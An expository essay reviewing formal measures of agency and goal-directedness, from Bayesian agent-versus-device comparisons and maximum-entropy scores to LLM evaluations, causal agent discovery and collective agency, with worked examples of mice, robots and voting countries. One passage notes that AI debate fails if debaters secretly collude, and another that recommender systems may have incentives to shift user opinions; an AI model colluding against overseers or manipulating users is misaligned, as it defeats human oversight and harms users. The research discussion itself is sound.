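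This assumes that the modeller had the charger in mind from the start. If the robot was equally likely to be heading for any of eight objects, the charger gets only an eighth of the agent model's prior probability, and the ratio falls to about 5. This figure leaves out the other seven goals, but a goal that fitted only five of the ten moves would add almost nothing to it.

Orseau and colleagues do not fix the error rate in advance either. In most of their tests, they treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. For the robot, this gives

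$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^9\,\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{110}$$

which is only about nine times the probability under random movement.

| What the modeller assumed in advance | Ratio in favour of the agent model |
|---|---|
| The goal and the error rate | 40 |
| The goal only | 9 |
| The error rate, with eight possible goals | 5 |
| Neither, with eight possible goals | 1.2 |

The same ten moves are therefore strong evidence for the agent model if the modeller predicted them, but almost none if the modeller found a goal to fit them afterwards.

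The trivial utility functions give the agent model no advantage in this comparison. If the robot gives every outcome the same utility, all its moves are equally good, so the agent model predicts random movement and the ratio is 1. The modeller could instead suppose that the robot wants to make one exact sequence of ten moves. One of the 1,024 possible sequences will match whatever the robot does, but if each is equally likely to be the goal, the agent model gives every path a probability of 1/1,024. Random movement gives the same probability, so the ratio is again 1.

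However, an explanation can easily fit the robot's moves better than random movement does. If the charger is in the east, the hypothesis that the robot goes east 90% of the time out of habit fits exactly as well as the agent model. If somebody moves the charger to the west, the two explanations predict opposite moves, and each move then favours one of them by nine to one.

Orseau and colleagues compared the agent model with stronger rivals than a coin toss. They steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to what was in the square ahead and to their own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

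| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another (one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (the goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon was far from optimal, but it favours the agent description even more strongly because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle turn whenever it met a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained that path better than the goal of avoiding walls did.

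The last three rows show how much the result depends on which explanations the modeller includes. The triangle that switched balloons looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals. The random path counts as a device with a probability of 92%, but this probability compares only two descriptions, and neither explains the path well. A description that gives each direction a one in four chance would score 138.6, better than both.

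The prior matters even more when the modeller allows every computable device. A device description can then include a general-purpose planner and a goal, so it is at most the planner's fixed length longer than the agent description. This limits how far the evidence can favour the agent model. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They accept that the result depends on the observer and call their definition of agency relative.

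### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. Goal-directedness, in their sense, is how well someone can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it optimises a given utility function. An agent may be more or less competent, so they first need to say what the supposition predicts at each level of competence. For each expected utility that the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it (the one with the highest entropy), which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision $D$ in situation $S$, these policies have the form

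$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d,\,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d',\,s]}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0 the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal one. With $n$ options, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is its advantage over random guessing at the best value of $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

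The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. The robot that went towards its charger nine times out of ten scores 0.37 per move, or 3.7 for ten moves, which is the logarithm of the ratio of 40.

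MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. However, $\beta$ can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The same ambiguity arises with the chess program whose goal is to lose, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

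If the modeller does not know the utility function, she chooses some variables and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. The problem of triviality returns if the variables include the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They leave the actions out and use only variables such as the mouse's final position. Orseau and colleagues instead allow for many possible goals by giving each a smaller prior.

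MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid where the system had to reach a goal square without being blown onto a cliff. As they replaced more of its moves with random ones, the score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true objective fell even though the policy was still optimal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The highest score over all objectives stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest goal squares, and this behaviour fitted a narrower objective better than the true one.

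The score compares a system's behaviour only with random behaviour, so a high score does not rule out a reflex. A mouse that always turned left would score 0, because the cheese is on the right half the time. But a mouse that automatically turned towards the smell would get the full 0.69, and Orseau and colleagues might well classify it as a device. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large problems.

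### Language models that stop measuring

When a language model fails at a task, it may be unable to do it, or it may not be using the ability it has. To separate these explanations, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare how well a language model performs with how well it could have performed given its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

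In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average. If a model could reach 17 cm given how accurately it measures, but reaches 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its accuracy allows.

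Everitt and colleagues first gave each language model the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. For the tower, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers with errors of that size. They tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The four main tasks used three to five blocks, with 30 runs of each setting. Besides the tower, the language models had to split the blocks into two towers of similar height, build such towers while random faults and irrelevant text interfered, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

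Most of the language models did not make full use of their abilities. Every one took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and then built poor towers anyway. The researchers ruled out text length as the explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was too small to be certain of.

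The language models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This supports treating goal-directedness as a property of the language model and not only of the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score shows that the language model was not doing all it could for the goal in the prompt. It may still have been pursuing that goal along with another, such as keeping its answers short, which Everitt and colleagues mention developers may have trained these systems to do. A modeller could then explain the missing measurements by adding a penalty to the utility function for each measurement taken. This is reasonable if she estimates the penalty from one task and uses it to predict the number of measurements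 in another. But if she chooses a new penalty for every task, she can explain any number of measurements.

### Acting on a mistaken map

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model following a simple habit such as preferring one direction.

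The researchers then added objects that the language model might mistake for goals. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves in this version, but 75% of them were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an agent model whose only objective is the goal square predicts most of the moves, but a habit explains many of the wrong ones.

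Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to decode, from the language model's internal activity, what the model took each square of the grid to contain. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the language model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that mistaken maps, and not a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial fraction of the failures.

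This is a sensible rival explanation, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open floor, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the language model's moves also fitted the decoded maps slightly less well than they fitted the real grids. The fit improved when the researchers considered up to ten possible positions for the goal and the language model. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any of these positions, adding positions can only improve the fit, so the original problem of triviality returns.

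It is also unclear whether the language model uses the information that the network decodes. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Does the goal exist apart from the model?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score describes only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it.

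Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less troubling than they look. In one, the cheese is missing, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one looking for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If both moves have the same utility, every value of $\beta$ predicts random movement, and any mouse scores 0 on the maximum-entropy measure. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the case without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and the mouse's movements provide no such evidence in a maze where nothing depends on what it does.

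Their objection about internal goals is also open to question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that other networks could not identify the task from the raw weights. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But two separately trained networks can do the same thing with very different weights, so this result does not rule out finding goals in the activity of a single network. Arghal and colleagues recovered the approximate position of a goal from the activity of GPT-OSS-20B. However, the prompt had included the goal's location, so this doesn't show that anyone could find a goal that nobody had specified.

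The case of two mice is harder. If they compete for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a smell. To decide which, the modeller has to consider what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse's behaviour is fixed, the modeller can avoid this by treating that mouse as part of the environment, but this doesn't work if it responds to the first. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require further assumptions about how the mice reason.

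Rajcic and Søgaard's best point is about how finely to describe a goal. We could say the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes the choice of description more pressing. If a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the step as towards the outcome. So a mouse that goes to the cheese to eat it is at least as goal-directed towards being in the cheese's square as towards eating.

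This objection is serious if a score is supposed to reveal the system's one true goal, but much less serious for an abstraction-first modeller, who claims only that her model is valid for stated queries. Two modellers who agree on the variables, the rival explanations and the priors will get the same score from the same behaviour, and that score may well count against what they both believed. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful in appropriate settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

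All three descriptions of the mouse's goal predict that it will turn towards the cheese, so a modeller who only wants to know which way it will turn doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who plans to release the mouse in a grocery store with several kinds of cheese, where the descriptions predict different behaviour.

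## Testing the model by changing the situation

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that turns towards the smell by reflex can make identical moves in an ordinary maze, however long anyone watches them. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change what a turn leads to. Suppose the floor becomes so icy that a mouse stepping left usually slides right. Once it has learned about the ice, the mouse that wants cheese will step away from the smell, while the reflex mouse will keep stepping towards it and missing the cheese.

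*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, even though no other size would block the pipe better.

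They object that Orseau and colleagues, who compared agent and device descriptions, considered only what a system actually does. That approach might count the rock as an agent. It also has little evidence to use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description of a goal could be shorter than the policy itself.

### A mouse on ice

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and steps left or right. It lands on the side it stepped towards 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left gets it with probability 0.3.

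An experimenter can change the ice, the usual place of the cheese, or both. The table shows what three mice would do after enough trials to learn the new odds. One wants the cheese, one habitually steps to the right, and one reflexively steps towards the side where the cheese usually is.

| Lands where it steps | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese after stepping right | Wants cheese | Habit | Reflex |
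|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left | Right | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right | Right | Left |

Moving the cheese reveals the habit but not the reflex, while changing the ice reveals both. Making both changes at once is a poor test for the habit, because a mouse that wants cheese will step right again, just as it would out of habit.

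Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a general procedure. They distinguish each variable from its mechanism, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its step is its policy. To find out whether one mechanism affects another, the experimenter varies the first, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the second changes.

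Two further experiments identify the decision and the goal. To check that the mouse's step is a decision, the experimenter removes the step's effects, for instance by making the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side whatever it does. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. If the mouse still follows the cheese, it is responding for some other reason, and the procedure does not count its step as a decision.

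To find the mouse's goal, the modeller removes the effects of each candidate goal. If the cheese turns up at random, regardless of where the mouse is, a mouse that wants cheese stops caring how slippery the ice is. Being in a particular square was therefore only a means of getting the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so it counts as the goal.

Changing the situation helps with the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raised about how finely to describe a goal. Just watching the mouse could not show whether it wanted the cheese or only to be in the cheese's square. But the answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she adds hunger, and the mouse loses interest in cheese that doesn't fill it, then the cheese is also a means, to relieving hunger.

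Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always pick the same policy when several are equally good. A real mouse on hopelessly slippery ice might keep following the cheese because doing so is no worse than anything else, and the procedure would then fail to identify it as an agent. Another assumption is that every agent maximises its expected utility, given the other agents' policies, in every situation the experimenter creates. The procedure therefore has to stipulate what counts as optimal before it starts, but nobody has to show that a mouse ought to choose that way.

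### How long the system has to adapt

A policy takes time to change, so the experimenter has to decide how long to wait. If she makes the ice slippery permanently and puts the mouse in the maze every day, the mouse can learn and adapt. If she makes the ice slippery for a single day without warning, even a mouse that wants cheese will step the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues count a change as a change to a mechanism only if it lasts or the system otherwise knows about it.

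She also has to decide whether the system includes the process that made it. If somebody replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so on this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished program usually keeps following the old one.

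A finished chess program is in the same position. If someone reversed the rules so that the checkmated player wins, the program would still try to avoid checkmate. Kenton and colleagues would not call the program by itself an agent, although the model "it picks the move most likely to win" predicts ordinary games just as well as before. An abstraction-first modeller can keep that model and add the scope condition that the rules stay the same, so she may not need such a strict definition of an agent for prediction.

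How a system came about can matter in practice. Everitt and others had proposed that a program recommending content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They argued that the program would then have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions, and therefore the program's recommendations. The original diagram is the same either way, so a modeller cannot settle the question by looking at it.

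### Who chooses the variables

The procedure starts from a list of variables and a way to set each of them. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024), taken from the journal version, accordingly says the algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract doesn't include this qualification.

Several readers thought this left out the hard part. The paper's lead author, zac_kenton, summarised it in a forum post, *Discovering Agents* (2022). Ryan Carey objected in a comment that the method works only after somebody has separated the mechanisms from the other variables, which requires knowing what counts as a policy. He doubted that there are right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as one, or whether an ant fights because it wants to save its queen. He thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify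 agents.

Tom Everitt, another co-author, agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that if the same situation repeats, the ordinary variables are enough to derive a natural division. He said that the reflex would have evolved differently in humans in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers.

The appeal to repetition works well for a mouse that learns slowly over many trials. Another critic argued that it works less well for people, because a person can change her policy halfway through a trial in response to a single event. The events that her policy is supposed to govern then also affect it, which makes mechanisms harder to distinguish from other variables. The same critic said that a mechanism may exist only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can alter it and the modeller knows it only through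 its effects.

These objections are fair against the claim that the procedure discovers agents from data. They matter less to someone testing an agent model she already has, because she has already had to name the options and the objective. zac_kenton had no results on the effect of using a coarser list of variables. He expects that it will not usually change whether a system contains any agents, though it may change how many there are and which variables count as decisions.

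He also guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This counts the pairs of variables to compare, but not the experiments each comparison takes. With 20 two-valued variables, the most direct way to show that one does not affect another is to try all 262,144 settings of the other 18. The paper mentions that faster methods exist. Everitt thought practicality hardly mattered, because the main value of the work is to clarify concepts.

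### Agents relative to a standard of rationality

A list of variables may contain several agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a modeller can treat several agents as one, as people do when they say a country wants something.

They first define a single agent, again using mechanisms. A rationality relation is a rule that lists, for every setting of the other mechanisms, the policies that would count as rational. The main one they use is best response. Given the setting $\tilde c$ of all the other mechanisms, a policy $\tilde s$ is a best response if

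$$\tilde s \in \arg\max_{\tilde s'} \; E_{\tilde s',\,\tilde c}\,[U]$$

that is, if no other policy has a higher expected utility while everything else, including the other agents' policies, stays as it is. A mechanism is then an agent relative to a rationality relation and a utility function if its policy is on the list in every setting. The mouse that wants cheese is an agent relative to best response and getting cheese. The reflex mouse is not, because it steps the wrong way when the ice reverses its steps.

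This definition requires the modeller to supply a notion of optimality. That suits the abstraction-first view, since the same system can pass with one notion and fail with another, and the modeller can test each.

With a constant utility function, every policy is a best response, so everything would count as an agent, as in the trivial explanations of the chess program. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. This excludes the rock and the mouse that always steps right, but it doesn't exclude constant utility functions. The reflex mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, so it is a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility function, even though the experiment on slippery ice would have shown that it only follows a reflex. Calling something a non-trivial agent is therefore informative only if the modeller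 also specifies its utility function.

### Matching changes at two levels

Jørgensen and colleagues decide when several agents form one by using causal abstraction, which Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) developed for models without agents. A researcher can change a detailed system, let it run and summarise the result, or she can summarise the change, make it in the high-level model and run that. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same answer. Wentworth's conditional-independence test, by contrast, compares what the details of two parts have in common and involves no changes.

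Let $\tilde y$ be a change to the low-level mechanisms, and let $\omega$ translate it into a change to the high-level ones. Let $\tau$ translate the low-level outcomes $V$ into high-level terms, and let $V^*$ be the outcomes in the high-level model. The condition is

$$P_{S(\tilde M;\,\tilde y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{S(\tilde M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of solutions of each model, meaning the combinations of policies in which every part responds as the model specifies. A model may have more than one solution, so each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be the same. The condition must hold for every change that $\omega$ covers, including no change. If every possible high-level change corresponds to some low-level one, the abstraction is called strong.

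The low-level model may itself contain agents, such as the citizens of a country, in which case it still describes behavior in terms of goals. This kind of test can show that a country behaves like an agent if its citizens do, but someone still has to test whether the citizens behave like agents.

### Two parts that do not maximise reward

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic's objective is to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to take the action with the highest estimate. Neither part has reward as its objective, yet the whole program seems to pursue reward.

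This had caused confusion. In 2019 Paul Christiano privately pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram, with the critic as the only agent, implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues traced the mistake to leaving out the actor, which their procedure identifies as a second agent. They also drew a simpler diagram with one agent that maximises reward, and called it accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues show why by proving that the simpler diagram is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model.

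Suppose the program can press one of two buttons. Button A turns on a light 30% of the time and button B 60% of the time. The program gets a reward with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. An accurate critic estimates 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for A and 0.56 for B, so the actor presses B. If an experimenter swaps the two reward probabilities, the estimates become 0.62 and 0.44, and the actor presses A. An agent that maximised reward would press the same buttons. The proof shows that the two models agree for every setting of the light and the rewards.

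It does not cover changes to the critic, because the critic has no counterpart in the one-agent model. If someone froze the critic's estimates at 0.38 and 0.56 and then swapped the rewards, the one-agent model would wrongly predict that the actor switches to A. The actor would keep pressing B and get a reward 44% of the time instead of 62%.

The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates for both buttons are correct. But the critic's objective depends only on its estimate for the button the actor presses. Suppose, with the original rewards, that the critic wrongly estimates B's value as 0 and the actor keeps pressing A. Both are playing a best response, because the critic's estimate for A is correct and the actor is pressing the button with the higher estimate. Yet the program gets 0.38 when it could get 0.56. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by defining the critic's estimates to be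 accurate for every action. The one-agent model therefore needs the condition that the critic has learned about the actions the actor does not take, which is one reason for engineers to make such programs explore.

### Groups whose parts never adapt

One might also want to show that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if the high-level model is a strong abstraction, none of the parts of the supposed agent changes its policy in response to anything, and the summary keeps every difference in what those parts observe.

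If no part adapts, each part responds to any given observation in the same way whatever else changes. The group must then do so too, because its behavior is only a summary of theirs.

The condition about observations matters because summarising observations can make a fixed policy seem to change. For example, a device might go left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a blue one. If the high-level model records only "a coloured light" and someone makes blue lights more common, the device will go right more often and seem to have changed its policy.

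They suggest that such results might eventually give some assurance about AI systems that debate each other before a human judge, a method that fails if the debaters secretly work together. This result would help only a little, because it does not apply if the debaters adapt and rules out less than one might hope if they don't. For example, a committee of chess programs that vote on each move, with nobody altering their code, would meet the conditions and so would not be a non-trivial agent in this sense, but its opponent should still expect it to try to win.

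### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulation in which five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, vote on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from her own country's pollution $q_c$, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world total $Q$. Her utility is

$$a\,q_c - b\,q_c^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from person to person. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences by lowering $a$, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed how much each country would pollute. They then asked whether they could predict the result by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, with its own coefficients $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$.

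If a country maximises such a function while the other countries' pollution stays fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_c - \delta_c\,Q, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{A_c}{B_c}, \quad \delta_c = \frac{D_c}{B_c}$$

So a country pollutes more if it gains more from pollution (a high $\alpha_c$), and less if it minds the world total (a high $\delta_c$) and the total is large.

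They tried three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report truthfully, and the country picks the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the median of the levels that citizens want. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changed preferences to produce a value of $\alpha_c$ for each country, then tested the predictions on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the preferences changed or, under random dictatorship, the average of those levels over many draws. The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

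| Voting rule | Error of the constant prediction | Error with countries as agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictatorship | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

With average preferences, total pollution would be about 8.3 before the changes, so the errors for VCG and median voting are only about 1% and 2% of the total. These small errors are weaker evidence than they seem that countries with these voting rules act as agents, because predicting no change is a very weak baseline and the agent model is very flexible.

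For any values of $\delta_c$, and any pollution levels whatever, the choice

$$\alpha_c = 2\,(q_c + \delta_c\,Q)$$

makes the agent model fit exactly. The network chooses a new $\alpha_c$ for each country every time preferences change, so no outcome of a vote could contradict the model. A country that set its pollution by some arbitrary formula, such as 3 minus the average tax, would also fit, as long as the network could learn the formula. The low errors therefore show mainly that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn. To find out whether the agent model helps, one could compare it with a network that predicts pollution directly, without any utility functions. The paper does not report such a comparison.

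The network also takes the preferences of all 1,000 citizens as input, so it could change what one country wants when only another country's citizens have changed their minds.

Under VCG, the country is an agent by construction, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the same form, with $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ as the sums of the citizens' coefficients. The error of 0.062 therefore measures only how well the network learned. The error for median voting is about twice as large. Some of the difference may arise because a different citizen can become the median voter as world pollution changes, and citizens differ in how much they mind it.

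The poor predictions under random dictatorship count only partly against the agent model. Given who the dictator is, the country maximises that citizen's utility function, which has the right form, so the agent model is exact. The network's inputs don't include who the dictator will be, and no model without that information could predict a random draw well. The condition for a valid abstraction compares probability distributions, but the researchers scored single predictions. The result does show that no fixed $\alpha_c$ and $\delta_c$ describe the country from one vote to the next.

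A stronger test would keep one country's citizens the same and change preferences only in the other four. The country's $\alpha_c$ and $\delta_c$ should then stay the same, so its pollution should fall along a straight line as the world total rises. The researchers used ten such changes per country to estimate $\delta_c$ under VCG and median voting. Under median voting, the fit of the ten points to a line would be real evidence about whether the country has a stable objective, but the paper gives only the final prediction errors. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how such a test could be run.

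### Two programs with the same goal

Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each pick 0 or 1 and have the same utility function. Each gets 2 if both pick 1, gets 1 if both pick 0, and gets nothing if they pick differently.

Suppose they are programs that play best responses. If both pick 1 or both pick 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may get stuck at 0. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 and 1. The low-level model therefore has two solutions and the high-level model has one, so the pair is not a valid agent.

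Now suppose that each program uses what the appendix calls first-mover rationality, which means that it chooses as if the other will respond to its choice in the best way. Picking 1 would then lead to 2 and picking 0 would lead to 1, so both pick 1. The pair now behaves exactly like one agent that plays a best response. (This needs a small addition when there are ties. If picking 0 together also paid 2, one program might pick 0 and the other 1, unless both break ties in the same way.)

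In both cases the question is whether the pair acts like a single agent that plays a best response. The answer changes because the programs behave differently, not because someone prefers a different notion of rationality. An experimenter can find out which kind of program she has by fixing the other program's choice at 0. A program that plays best responses will pick 0 and get 1, and a first mover will pick 1 and get nothing. This supports the abstraction-first view, since a modeller can use either notion of rationality to make predictions and discover which is correct for these programs.

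A designer who wants the two programs to act as one can't choose between the designs this way. First movers always coordinate with each other, but they do badly with a partner that is stuck at 0. Programs that play best responses can adapt to that partner, though they may get stuck themselves. If she knows which partners her programs will meet, she can compare the scores. Otherwise she needs a standard for judging a program across different partners, which an optimality-first theorist wants her to settle beforehand.

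The choice of notion of rationality matters even more in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. If the copies play best responses, as causal decision theorists do, both defect and fail to maximise their total score. First-mover rationality doesn't help, because the best response to either move is to defect. Copies that follow functional decision theory both cooperate, which maximises the total. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the effect of different decision theories on groups to future work.

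Copies also cause a problem for the experiment. To see whether one copy plays a best response, the experimenter has to fix the other's policy while leaving the first unchanged, so the two are no longer copies. A program that follows functional decision theory would defect against every fixed opponent she tried, just as a program that follows causal decision theory would. If she tested it only this way, she would wrongly predict that two copies of it will defect against each other.

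## What to do when the model fails

*Reducing Agents*, a forum post about where agent models break down, gives the example of a robot that has beaten someone at Connect Four 37 times in a row and whose code searches explicitly for the best move. Its opponent models it as picking the move most likely to win. Just as the robot is about to drop its next piece, she covers the top of the board for a few seconds. The robot lets go anyway, doesn't detect that the piece never landed, and loses its turn, which it could have kept by waiting.

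If this happens every time she covers the board, it was not a slip, and she has to change her model. She has five options.

| Repair | Revised model of the robot |
|---|---|
| Narrow the scope condition | It picks the best move as long as nobody touches the board |
| Redraw the boundary | The agent is only the search program, which sees the position stored in memory and sends instructions to the arm |
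| Change the objective | It aims to win the game stored in its memory |
| Weaken the notion of optimality | It plays as well as any program could on a robot that can't tell whether a piece has landed |
| Drop the agent model | It does whatever its code says |

All five models fit what happened, but they make different predictions in other situations. For instance, an engineer might add a sensor that detects whether a piece has landed, without changing the code. The best program for the improved robot would wait for the board to clear, but the existing program would still let go. The model with the weaker notion of optimality would then fail, while the other four would still fit.

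### Narrowing the scope or moving the boundary

Narrowing the scope condition is the repair that gives up the least, because it keeps every prediction that worked. *Reducing Agents* argues that any agent model simpler than the robot's code will fail in some situation. A modeller should therefore expect to need a scope condition and find out where and how her model fails.

She also has to be able to check the condition before she makes a prediction. For example, she can check whether anybody is touching the board, but "the robot isn't confused" is no use as a condition if she can recognise confusion only by seeing the robot play badly.

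An engineer who only wants to predict the robot's moves can narrow the model's scope without making a new judgement about what is optimal. If she sells the robot to families with small children, she also has to decide what it should do when a hand is in the way.

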